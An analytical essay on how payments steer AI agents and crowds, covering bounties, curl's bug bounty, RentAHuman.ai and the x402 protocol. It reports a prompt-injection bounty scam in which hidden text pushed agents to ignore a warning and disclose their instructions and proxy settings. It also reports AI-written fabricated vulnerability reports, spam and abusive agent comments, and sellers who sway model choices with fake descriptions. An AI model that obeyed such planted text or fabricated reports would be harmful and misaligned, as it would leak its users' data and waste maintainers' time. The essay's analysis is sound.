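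Status can also make one person's payment discourage another's. *Crowding-Out in Content Monetization Under Pay What You Want* (2025) reports an experiment on a Chinese platform in which fake viewers sent tips of random sizes at random times to some streams but not others. The broadcasters' faces looked happier when they received the extra tips, but real viewers tipped less, chatted less and left sooner. The effect appeared mainly among people who had previously tipped heavily, and the number of likes, which the platform shows without names, didn't fall. The paper suggests that viewers were competing for status and gave up when others outspent them.

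This differs from the mapping agent's auction, where a higher offer from the cycling clubs forces the delivery company to pay more. It also suggests that someone with enough money could use Sybil identities (fake tippers) to drive off the other big tippers. A streamer could more cheaply inflate the audience figure.

TikTok has tried a more direct exchange with a feature called Viewer Wishes, which lets some streamers list up to six actions and tie each to a particular gift, such as a greeting for a rose, Social Media Today reports. The feature resembles the act of PinkyDoll, a streamer who became famous in 2023 for performing robotic gestures in return for gifts and at one point made thousands of dollars a day. The streamer writes the menu of actions and prices on TikTok, whereas the payers write the menus in Bernheim and Whinston's model. A TikTok gift therefore works as an instruction only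 for actions the streamer has already agreed to perform.

### Steering an actor for free

*BeeMe* (Pescetelli, Cebrian and Rahwan, 2020) describes online crowds trying to steer two actors without paying. On Halloween night in 2018, the actors walked around the campus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a camera streamed what was in front of them. The audience, with 1,935 logins, was randomly divided between the actors. People suggested what their actor should do next, and an operator in a control room chose a command and relayed it through an earpiece. The crowds had about an hour to complete ten missions.

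The designers had built a voting system for choosing commands, but people used the ordinary chat because it was faster. The 683 people who chatted wrote 6,102 messages, about 35 for each of the 175 actions the actors performed. The operators had instructions to relay only what the crowd agreed on, but they passed on one of the most frequent suggestions for just 36% of one actor's actions and 22% of the other's. They sometimes relayed a command that only one person had suggested, perhaps because they were overloaded or wanted to move the story along.

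Some people complained that nobody had told the actor to make tea, and others decided that the whole event was scripted. They were much more patient when the operator's command had at least some basis in the chat. Pescetelli and colleagues also replaced the operator with simple programs that ranked suggestions by how often and how recently people had made them. The best of these roughly matched the operator's choice about 30% of the time, or 84% when the researchers excluded cases where the command appeared in the chat at most once.

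Free access also attracted people who wanted to spoil the game. Some told the actors to undress, while others repeated irrelevant commands in capital letters, hoping the operator would give in. Both crowds still completed all ten missions, and both cooperated at the end, when each had to decide whether to betray the other.

Without a fee, the operators had to filter requests themselves, and they had more influence than any member of the crowd. They could ignore a request to undress no matter how many people made it, while a rule based on payments or votes would not have blocked it by itself.

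### Volume, intent and authority

Fees reduce the number of messages. Neuro-sama's viewers sent more than 650 chat messages for every paid one, and Freysa's developers lowered their maximum fee because too few people were playing. A BeeMe player who typed the same irrelevant command twenty times would probably have stopped sooner if each command had cost $1. Fees also make it expensive for one person to pose as many. dev.fun, which runs contests between AI agents, describes its entry fees as a "sybil filter" that keeps the field fairly serious.

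A fee deters the people who value sending a message least, who aren't necessarily the people who mean harm. A joke may not be worth $20 to anyone, while a message with a 1% chance of winning $12,920 is worth about $129 on average. Raising the price to $100 would therefore deter jokers but still leave attackers a reason to pay. Freysa's fee may have made the remaining messages more dangerous on average, since the people most willing to pay were those who thought they had found a way to win the prize.

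Paying to send an agent a message doesn't give the payer authority over it. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, Freysa's players would have ranked below the developers who told it to keep the money, however much the players paid. A program that pays a fee for each software call doesn't gain authority by paying either. Freysa was vulnerable because the model that read the players' arguments could also release the money, so a player who confused it didn't need anyone's permission. In *APort Vault* (2026), a contest to talk a payment agent into forbidden transfers, nobody claimed the top prize of $5,000 for beating a version with a separate authorisation check.

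## Coding agents that chase bounties

Agents that chase bounties earn money only if the payer accepts their work. They pay no entry fee, unlike Freysa's players, who paid for every attempt. Open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and improve, have long used bounties to attract help, and coding agents now compete for them.

### How a bounty steers an agent

The owner of a bounty-hunting agent typically tells it to earn money and lets it choose the work. The agent searches GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, for issues (entries in a project's public list of faults and requests) that offer a reward. It picks one, changes the code and submits the change as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers can merge into the program or close. Under the rules of *Agent Bounty Program*, a small scheme that invites both agents and people, each issue's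 title includes the price, and the money goes to the agent's digital wallet once the maintainers merge its work.

A project's maintainers can redirect a coding agent by offering a larger bounty than any competing listing, even if they and the agent's owner have never heard of each other.

Suppose a project offers $500 for a new feature. An attempt costs an agent $20 in model usage and has a 60% chance of being good enough to merge. An agent that enters alone expects to make 0.6 × $500 − $20 = $280. If ten equally capable agents enter, at least one will almost certainly succeed, but each has only about a 10% chance of being paid. Each then expects to make $50 − $20 = $30, so it's still worth entering. Expected profit reaches zero only with 25 agents, which together spend $500 to win $500, as in any all-pay contest with free entry.

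A maintainer also has to read the submissions. Suppose each takes an hour, the maintainer's time is worth $60 an hour, and the maintainer reads them in order of arrival until one is good enough. If 60% are good enough, the maintainer reads 1.7 on average, at a cost of $100. If only 5% are, the average rises to 20 and the cost to $1,200, more than twice the $500 bounty. The entrants pay none of this. An agent that can produce a poor submission for $1 gains on average by sending it whenever its chance of winning is above 0.2%. If it also had to pay for the maintainer's hour, it would need a chance above 12%.

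Reading submissions in order of arrival also rewards speed. *Bot Farms and Dead Repos*, a post by an AI agent that hunts bounties, describes an issue that drew five pull requests with consecutive numbers within two hours, and another that drew eight in 36 hours. Some were stubs that changed a line or two, apparently to hold a place in the queue. The agent spent twenty minutes planning work for a $3,500 bounty before finding that the project hadn't merged anything since September 2023.

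Accounts of agents' earnings are mostly anonymous anecdotes, but they consistently describe poor returns. In *Testing Claude's ability to earn money on open-source bounties*, the developer ztc00 tried to replicate an agent that had worked alone for 22 hours and made $16.88. *Experimenting with Claude AI for Open-Source Bounties* (2026) reports that the attempt earned nothing, with a $20 budget and 60 fresh issues to choose from. In *10 PRs, 1 Bounty*, an agent posting as hermesxclaw-ctrl (2026) reported one reward from ten pull requests. Many listings may not be real offers. *I Scanned 1,500 GitHub Bounties With an AI Agent* (Dyc-lgtm, 2026) found that only about 30 of 1,560 issues labelled "bounty" offered real money.

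### A $900 bounty at Archestra

Archestra, a start-up with an open-source product, offered $900 for a feature it wanted. *Let's talk about AI slop* (Iskhakov, 2026), written by the company's chief technology officer, describes what followed. Several people proposed plans and began serious work. Then AI accounts posted pointless "implementation plans" and sometimes abused the maintainers, until the issue had 253 comments. Each comment notified everyone on the team who was following the project, so messages from the people doing the work got lost.

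The problem spread to issues beyond that bounty. One, a request for support for another model provider, drew 27 pull requests, most of which their senders hadn't tried to test. One employee spent half a day every week cleaning up. At $60 an hour, that time would cost more than the $900 bounty within four weeks.

Archestra first built a bot that scored contributors by their merged pull requests and a few other signals. The scores helped the team tell contributors apart but didn't stop the spam. A second bot, the "AI sheriff", closed some legitimate pull requests. In April 2026, the company blocked everyone who hadn't completed an onboarding process from opening issues, submitting code or commenting. Newcomers now have to accept rules on the use of AI and pass a CAPTCHA. GitHub had no setting to admit only a list of approved people, but it had one to admit only previous contributors, so Archestra's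 software makes each approved person a contributor by adding a small change to the project in their name.

Iskhakov calls this a "nuclear option". The form takes a real contributor little effort, and an agent can presumably still get in if its owner spends a few minutes on it. The gate would mainly stop unsupervised agents.

### curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. In April 2019, it began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports, as its lead developer recalls in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). By September 2025, almost 600 reports had come in, and three or four more arrived each week. Assessing one took between a few hours and several days, and usually occupied several of the security team's seven members, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From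 suspicion to published curl CVE*.

In 2024, roughly 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. Stenberg estimates that under 5% did in 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he analyzes a typical AI-written report. The supposedly faulty function didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the reporter's record of the debugging session was made up.

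Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a report can take two to eight hours of a maintainer's unpaid time. At that rate, if 15% of a project's reports are valid, its maintainers spend about 13 to 53 hours on reports for each real flaw. If 5% are valid, they spend 40 to 160 hours.

Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty on 31 January 2026. The maintainers blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. They didn't blame AI as such, and *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports. The project moved its reports to GitHub, found that this worked badly, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl security moves again*.

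By April, the invented reports had almost vanished. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities back at 15–16%, and many more of the rest identified ordinary bugs than before. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all involved AI.

Better models were probably a larger cause of the improvement than the end of curl's bounty. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, which curl's decision can't explain. Removing the money may have discouraged people from making things up, but it clearly didn't reduce the number of reports.

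The workload kept growing. In May, Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time (quoted in Willison, 2026, *26th May 2026*). The team refused all vulnerability reports during July, which *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) describes as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. For a time in October, the team received about ten reports a day. The project then began handling all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw.

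Some unpaid reports have been very valuable. Anthropic reported a flaw that curl rated "high", the first with that rating since 2023 (Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week*, 14 November 2026). curl then joined Anthropic's free scanning service and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counts five as real, all of low severity, and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the change recommended in one report would have created the vulnerability described there.

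curl still pays nothing for vulnerability reports. On 5 December, it had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, according to that day's *Daniel's week*. The team had put off another 25 findings from the scanner until after the release.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth rewards readers who report errors in his books with cheques from an imaginary bank. Although the money involved is trivial, Newsroom America (2026) reports that he too has temporarily stopped taking error reports, because readers can generate them faster than he can check them.

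### Bounties that nobody intended to pay

Many of the entrants at Archestra and curl were dishonest, though the payers were honest. An agent that chases bounties also has to trust the payer, who can promise a bounty without putting up any money.

In May and June 2026, a GitHub repository called OpenAgents listed programming tasks with bounties of roughly $2,000 to $9,000. The owner posted a warning that the bounties were "symbolic" and part of an academic study of contributions, and that nothing would go into a working product. Further down the same page, the owner promised payment after each merge, in a choice of currencies, and gave agents two hours to finish most tasks. The owner also told automated systems to ignore the warning, in text that programs could read but people viewing the page couldn't see.

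Unusually, many of the tasks required agents to paste in the full instructions they had received before starting work, along with details of the computer they were running on. In response, one agent published the beginning of its instructions and the name of its working folder, and another included its network proxy settings. A third contributor asked the maintainers to delete two pull requests after realising that they contained private data.

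An automatic program closed the submissions and invited the agents to try again within two hours, and many did. By late June, the numbering of the repository's issues and pull requests had passed 5,500. In May, someone had posted a warning that agents wouldn't get paid, but the same program closed and locked it.

The repository also contained sample disclosures in OpenAgents' *CONTRIBUTORS.json*, including one from an agent supposedly told to rank bounties by size and pursue the largest. The owner may have invented the samples to show agents what to reveal, so they are weak evidence of how people instruct such agents.

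This is another case of prompt injection, but it was cheaper than the attacks on Freysa because the attacker paid no fee and offered no real prize. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a bounty listing has no authority of its own, but an owner who tells an agent to meet whatever conditions a bounty sets comes close to delegating authority to everyone who can post one.

Some agents became more careful. Later submissions to OpenAgents gave only a name, a software version and a date. On another bounty project, an agent withdrew two pull requests after finding that the maintainers had merged nothing for over a year.

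### Agents that hire people

On RentAHuman.ai, which opened in February 2026, AI agents post the bounties and people do the work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 bounties publicly visible on 20 February. Together these offered 12,049 places for workers, at a median of $25 per worker.

At least 99 of the bounties came through channels meant for software. A person can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI decided to hire anyone. But the busiest account posted 20 bounties with a median gap of 28 seconds, which would be hard to do by hand.

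Two researchers independently labelled every bounty and sorted the abusive ones into six categories.

| Category | Bounties | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create Gmail accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with 500 places |
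| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as someone else |
| Getting past login codes | 1 | $60 | Help with a one-time code |

The largest category is also the most debatable. Phoning a library looks harmless, but the same system could send people to check on a target's movements, and one bounty offered payment for finding and approaching a named person in San Francisco. The people answering these calls are bystanders, like the users of Gmail and the employers in the interviews. The workers may not know what they are part of either, since the site listed 300 of the 303 posters as human.

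Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven screening rules that look for signs such as a request to move the conversation to WhatsApp, or hundreds of places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 bounties, 51 of which the researchers counted as abusive. They don't explain why the six categories add up to only 35. They wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 bounties, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially once posters learned to reword their requests. They also propose limits on how fast an account can post, human approval for risky tasks, and labels that disclose when a poster is a program.

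People who work for these bounties can also go unpaid. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application and never paid. The site held payments in escrow, where a third party keeps the money until the work is done, but this didn't help because the poster got the work before owing anything. Of 37 bounties marked as completed, 35 had no record of a hired worker. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this trick is widespread, and propose that once people have applied for a task, the poster should have to pay or formally reject them before closing it.

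### Making entrants bear some of the cost

A deposit is the most direct way to charge entrants for a reviewer's time. In the $500 example, an agent with a $1 submission and a 1% chance of winning expects to gain $4. If it also had to put down a $10 deposit, refunded only if it won, it would expect to lose about $6. Each of the ten good agents would still expect to gain $21. A $60 deposit, enough to pay for the hour of reading, would drive the good agents away too, because nine of the ten must lose their deposits.

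The project could instead refund everyone who made an honest attempt, but then someone has to judge honesty, and the project profits by judging harshly. For most of the scanner's 45 reports to curl, the judge would have to decide whether someone who reports a real bug as a vulnerability should lose the deposit.

Deposits at least work against Sybil identities, since a hundred accounts need a hundred deposits, but per-account limits don't. *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026 explains that curl now lets each contributor have only two pull requests open at once. Someone with ten accounts could have twenty open.

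Screening by reputation burdens honest contributors less, but reputation is easy to manufacture. An agent calling itself Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in its first two weeks on GitHub in February 2026. Some large projects merged its work, and it then cited those merges when asking maintainers for paid jobs. A scoring system like Archestra's would presumably have rated the agent well, perhaps rightly if its code was good.

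Requiring invitations would keep out nearly all the junk, but also every newcomer. Losing newcomers would hurt curl. According to *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026, the project had already merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and many of them had help from AI.

GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent project, makes contributors' agents do the checking instead. The pull request template includes a test plan, worded to prompt the agent to run the program and try out its own change. Automatic checks block code without enough tests. The contributor must also sign a legal agreement in a web browser, which agents currently do badly, so a person usually has to get involved. Maintainers now rarely receive code that doesn't work, but they do receive working code they don't want, which tests can't filter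 out.

Checking whether a project has ever paid a bounty protects the agents but not the reviewers. This check would have exposed OpenAgents, but it would also steer agents away from an honest project posting its first bounty. Escrow could solve that problem if the money were released based on a test that neither side controls.

Bounties can still buy useful work. Archestra's $900 attracted competent people before bots outnumbered them, and a payer who wants a specific feature has few other ways to get strangers to build it. curl has less reason to pay for bug reports, because companies supply them for free. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, advertises his security firm by describing the flaws it found in curl, months after the rewards had ended.

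The curl project lacks people to judge the reports. According to Stenberg's October slides, fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, but assessing a report takes hours to days, and the better ones take longer. A sponsor with $500 to spend on curl would probably do more good by paying a maintainer to read reports for a day than by offering a bounty for another flaw. For a little-known project, however, a bounty may be the only way to get attention, since no company will scan it for publicity. Such a project may also have only one maintainer, who would have to read whatever the agents send.

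## Pay-per-call services and the x402 protocol

A pay-per-call service posts a price and the buyer pays for each call separately, so the service has less risk of working unpaid than a bounty hunter, who can work for days and earn nothing. The buyers are often programs, which can't easily open an account or enter a card number at every site they use. x402 is a protocol, or shared set of rules for software, that lets them pay without doing either. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released it in May 2025. Nearly all x402 payments use USDC, a dollar stablecoin.

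### One paid call

The Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* traces a single call under version 2 of the protocol, released in December 2025. A program asks a server to count how often each word appears in a text. This first request carries no payment, so the server replies with code 402, which means "payment required" and had gone almost unused since the 1990s. The reply has a header, a labelled line sent before the message itself, that lists the tool, the price ($0.0011), the currency, the network, the seller's address and a time limit of 60 seconds.

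The buyer's program then signs an authorisation to move exactly $0.0011 from its wallet to the seller's address before a stated time. The authorisation contains a random number that the USDC contract will accept only once. The program repeats its request with the authorisation attached, and the server checks the signature. A third party, the *facilitator*, submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The contract then moves the money, and the server returns the word counts with a receipt. The Foundation's server only simulated the transfer, but the signature was genuine.

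The seller learns the buyer's wallet address and what the buyer asked for, and can look up the wallet's other payments on the blockchain. *Hardening x402* (2026) warns that payment requests also carry a web address, a description and a reason, which reach the seller and the facilitator as plain text and may include a name or an email address. The seller doesn't learn who owns the wallet, whom the buyer is acting for, or whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent made the call. Ten wallets could belong to ten customers or to one customer using Sybil identities. This hardly matters to someone selling word counts, since every wallet pays the same price for the same thing, but it makes x402's usage figures hard to interpret.

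### Charging for single tools

The word counter in this example runs on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. MCP's release of 28 July 2026 puts the tool's name in a header. A company's gateway, the program that screens incoming traffic, can now count and charge for calls by reading the header instead of opening each message. The release also removed sessions, in which a program identified itself once and then made a series of linked calls. Each call is now independent, which suits a seller who charges per call.

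If one address offers the word counter at $0.0011 and a legal search at $2, the gateway can tell from the header which price applies. As the Foundation points out, the gateway still has to check that the header matches the message. Otherwise a buyer could name the word counter in the header, request the legal search in the message, and pay only $0.0011.

### When a separate payment costs too much

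Facilitators currently pay the network's fee for each transfer, though they may eventually want to recover the cost. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the fees for 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain at about $355,583, or 0.26 cents each.

Brave, a search company, charges software 0.5 cents per search. A fee of 0.26 cents adds 52% to that price, and it is more than twice the price of a call to the word counter. If an agent pays for 1,000 Brave searches one at a time, it spends $5 on searches and $2.60 on fees. With a prepaid account, the agent could transfer $5 once, for a fee of 0.26 cents, and Brave could deduct each search from the balance in its own records.

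An agent that prepays may lose money by not using its whole balance. If it deposits $5 and never recovers what is left, paying for each search separately is cheaper for up to 658 searches, even with the fees. Prepaying therefore makes sense for an agent that searches all day, but not for one that makes three searches and never returns.

The Machine Payments Protocol, built by the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, lets an agent authorise a spending limit once and then make many small payments without a blockchain transaction for each, according to Dune, a blockchain data company. The protocol was still small in spring 2026. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports about $25,000 in payments in its first few weeks.

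### Who is paying

Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September 2026 (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). The total was about 1,500 in mid-2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that more than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. The median new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, compared with 73 days in late 2025. The largest category of purchases was the use of language models (FintecDaily, 2026, *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？*).

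TRM Labs, another analysis firm, found few AI agents using the same protocol. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, starts with $52.7 million across 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains. He removes wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That leaves $25.62 million of likely commerce.

Hodge then applies two tests to identify agents. The looser test counts any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. Agents account for 7.5% of the $25.62 million (about $1.9 million) under the looser test and 0.6% (about $154,000) under the stricter one.

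| Count | Blockchains and period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Base, to September 2026 | 138.5 million | not given |
| TRM Labs | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, same period | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |

The Chainalysis and TRM reports are compatible. TRM's count is larger mainly because it covers two more blockchains. Chainalysis's 87% is a share of payments, while TRM's 0.6% to 7.5% is a share of dollars, so TRM's range doesn't show that agents made only a few percent of the 138.5 million payments. A small number of large payments make up most of the dollar total. Roy writes in *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value in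 an earlier Chainalysis report.

TRM's tests probably miss some agents, as Hodge acknowledges. An agent that used Brave for every search would pay $0.005 each time, and the tests would classify it as a script because the amount never varied. But Ling and colleagues also found little independent demand using a different method, which traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. On Base, 21% of payments went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Only 15%, or about 20 million payments, reached anyone who might be an independent seller.

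Some of that internal traffic may be innocent. For example, a company may fund its customers' agents and also sell to them. Still, producing a high payment count is cheap, because the facilitator pays the fees and the money can return to the sender. An agent that chose sellers by their number of past payments would be easy to fool.

The totals also depend heavily on what counts as an x402 payment. Ling and colleagues count only transfers through known facilitators. Counting every transfer on Base with the same kind of signature would have increased the number of payments by less than 3%, but raised their value from $44 million to $772 million. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition and attributes almost all of its $2.6 billion to a single bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains.

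### Posted prices when payers compete

Suppose the mapping agent sells routes for one cent each and can compute 100 a minute. If the delivery company wants 50 in a given minute and cyclists want 30, everyone who pays gets a route. The agent doesn't have to weigh the company's wishes against the cyclists', as it did when it had a single hour to sell.

On a busy morning, the company wants 90 routes in one minute, each worth 5 cents to it, and cyclists want 60, each worth 2 cents to them. All 150 requests come with a valid payment. If the agent picks 100 at random, it serves about 60 of the company's requests and 40 of the cyclists'. Those routes are worth about $3.80 to the buyers, and the project collects $1.

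The agent could instead auction the 100 routes and charge every winner the highest losing bid. If everyone bids their true value, the company gets all 90 of its routes, cyclists get the other 10, and each route costs 2 cents. The routes are now worth a total of $4.70 to the winners, and the project collects $2. The cyclists gained 40 cents at the posted price, but they gain nothing in the auction because they pay exactly what a route is worth to them.

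A queue works well if the rush is short, since the 50 people left over wait only a minute. If 150 requests keep arriving every minute, the queue grows by 50 a minute, and buyers wait longer without the project earning anything from the delay. Serving requests in order of arrival also favors buyers with faster software, as it did on Arbitrum before Timeboost. The agent could raise its posted price, but it would have to guess the right one. At 3 cents, only the company would buy, and a tenth of the agent's capacity would go unused.

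Almost all x402 sellers post fixed prices. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the protocol's security, found that 99.6% of the 915 sellers in Coinbase's directory offered only fixed prices. Services whose computing costs vary, such as research and code writing, typically charged one cent.

A fixed price is risky for a seller whose costs depend on the question. A language model may do a lot of hidden reasoning before it gives a short answer. Suppose producing a given answer can cost the seller anything from C₁ to C₂, and the seller sets a price *P* based only on the visible answer. A buyer with an easy question pays *P*/C₁ times what the answer cost to produce. An attacker who provokes as much reasoning as possible makes the seller spend C₂/*P* times what the attacker pays. The product of these two ratios is C₂/C₁, so lowering one raises the other,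 and at least one of them is √(C₂/C₁) or more.

If costs range from 1 cent to 9 cents, the best compromise is to charge 3 cents. The honest buyer then pays three times the cost, and the attacker gets three times what they paid for. Charging for the hidden reasoning as well would avoid this, but buyers would have to trust the seller's count of it.

### Replayed payments and missing deliveries

A web server can answer in milliseconds, while a blockchain takes seconds to record a payment. Many sellers deliver before the payment is final, and attackers can exploit the delay.

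Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one paid request to a service on a test network. In the worst round, the service delivered 248 times and collected one payment of a tenth of a cent. Ling and colleagues used real money on Coinbase's facilitator, sending 20 copies at a time in 50 rounds. They got a second delivery in three rounds, but never a third. A seller can prevent such replays by recording each payment's identifier before delivering.

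The buyer's signature covers the amount, the seller and the expiry time but not the item, so a payment for one item can unlock another at the same price. Ling and colleagues did this in all 100 attempts against a test shop, and none of Coinbase's four official software kits adequately checked for it. The shop still receives the right amount, but a buyer could get an item that had sold out or was reserved for certain customers.

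Sellers lose more under a less common scheme in which the buyer signs a spending limit and the seller deducts the cost afterwards. On one live AI service, Ling and colleagues set a limit of one cent and sent 50 requests at once. Each request passed the check because none of the others had been charged yet. The service delivered 4.7 cents' worth of text and collected about a tenth of a cent.

The same scheme can drain a buyer's budget. Someone who intercepts an authorisation for $1 can reuse it for up to 99 more calls at one cent each. The attack worked in all ten of Ling and colleagues' trials, but it requires seeing the request in transit, for example through a company's logging software.

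An interceptor can also cause a buyer to pay and receive nothing. Li and colleagues copied an authorisation on the test network and submitted it before the facilitator did. The buyer's money went to the seller, but the seller's own attempt to collect it then failed, so the seller refused to deliver. The attacker gains nothing directly, because the authorisation names the seller as the recipient, but could use the attack to sabotage a competitor's sales.

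Waiting for the blockchain to confirm a payment protects sellers against transfers that later disappear, but in Li and colleagues' simulations, the strongest protection lengthened the wait from 1.6 seconds to 25.1, a long time for a half-cent search. Waiting also wouldn't stop an interceptor from submitting the payment first. Buyers can limit their losses by keeping little money in an agent's wallet.

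A dishonest seller can get agents to choose it without intercepting anything. Li and colleagues built a copy of a public directory of x402 services and asked three language models to pick a service for each of 180 tasks. When they added one fake seller per category, with a description written to appeal to models, the models chose it about 70% of the time. With ordinary descriptions, one fake seller won 27.5% of choices, and five Sybil identities together won 60.2%. The models saw only ten sellers at a time, so five fakes could win half the choices even if the models picked at random. The fakes did worst in crowded categories such as cryptocurrency, where five of them won at most 20% of choices.

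## Organisations that let market prices decide

The buyer of an x402 call pays for something it wants. Traders in a decision market buy shares to make a profit, so they can influence an organisation's choice without caring what it chooses.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy as a way to govern whole countries. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes that voters say what they want and traders say how to get it. Elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare, and a policy would pass if traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it. The voters are the principals and the traders are the payers, so citizens who never trade still have a say in the goal.

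### One proposal at MetaDAO

The main users of futarchy so far are DAOs, or decentralised autonomous organisations, which keep and spend their money through smart contracts. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) describes MetaDAO, which opened on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, as the first to use futarchy at scale. MetaDAO uses it to govern itself and runs markets for other DAOs. The goal is to raise the price of the organisation's own token, so nobody has to measure welfare afterwards.

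By March 2025, MetaDAO had approved a launchpad, a service to help new projects raise money and adopt futarchy from the start. The example below uses invented prices to show how such a proposal passes.

Suppose the token trades at $10. The program opens two markets, one where trades count only if the proposal passes and one where they count only if it fails. A trader who deposits $105 gets 105 pass-dollars and 105 fail-dollars. She thinks the launchpad will make the token worth $12, so she spends all her pass-dollars on ten pass-tokens at $10.50 each.

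If the proposal passes, her pass-tokens become ten real tokens and her fail-dollars become worthless. If it fails, her pass-tokens become worthless and her fail-dollars turn back into $105, as if she had never traded. Someone who thinks the launchpad is a waste of money can deposit tokens and sell the pass-tokens.

When trading ends, the program compares the average prices over the whole period. If pass-tokens averaged $10.40, fail-tokens averaged $10, and the required margin is 2%, the proposal passes and the program carries it out, for example by releasing a payment.

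Averaging makes a brief push on the price nearly useless. Raising the pass price by 10% for one hour of a three-day market raises the average by 0.14%. *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025) describes two further protections. The program can limit how far the recorded price moves at each update, and proposers must lock up money in the markets before trading starts, which makes prices more expensive to move.

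### What the markets have decided

By early March 2025, nine DAOs had made 62 decisions through MetaDAO, according to Galaxy. Since the second version of the platform opened in May 2024, traders had made 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million. Trades averaged about $219 each, or roughly $54,000 per decision at 246 trades per decision.

Galaxy suggests that the small trades give small participants more influence than they have at Aave and Uniswap, two large DAOs where the average vote carries more than $450,000 of voting power. The comparison is doubtful, because voting doesn't use up a voter's tokens and one trader can make many trades. Participation varied. A DAO called Sanctum attracted 1,648 people to four decisions, but Galaxy warns that some may have been hoping for free tokens.

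Galaxy reports no attempts to manipulate these markets. But $54,000 of trading wouldn't be much of an obstacle to someone whose proposal asks for several hundred thousand dollars.

Optimism, which runs a family of Ethereum rollups, tried futarchy for grants in 2025. Participants used play money to forecast how much each of 23 candidates would increase the value of deposits on its networks, and the five with the highest forecasts received grants. People who predicted correctly were to receive some of Optimism's tokens in June. Since they could win real tokens but lose only play money, they had some reason to bet on long shots. The value of deposits also rises with cryptocurrency prices, so it is a noisy measure of what a grant achieved. The five highest of 23 rough forecasts will also tend to include some that were too high.

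*Futarchy in decentralized science* asks whether futarchy would have changed ten past decisions at VitaDAO, which funds research on ageing, and finds that it would have matched the members' vote every time. This finding comes from the researchers' own estimates, as they ran no markets. Already knowing the results, they estimated what each proposal was worth if it passed and if it failed, and assumed futarchy would pick the option with the higher number. For a drug company that VitaDAO voted to fund by 51.6%, they entered 1 for passing, because the company was successfully set up, and 0 for failing. Any funded project that succeeded would score above zero under this method, so the simulation was almost certain to match the vote to fund it.

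The study's survey of 13 science DAOs is more informative. One proposal at AthenaDAO drew six votes, a turnout of about 1.3%. Most of the DAOs with a reported proposal rate made no more than one proposal a month. A market needs people who disagree and are willing to trade, and several of these organisations would struggle to find them.

### When adoption is good news

A pass price estimates what an organisation will be worth in the cases where it adopts the proposal, which doesn't necessarily show the effect of adopting it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015, and the blogger Dynomight has since argued it most forcefully, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*.

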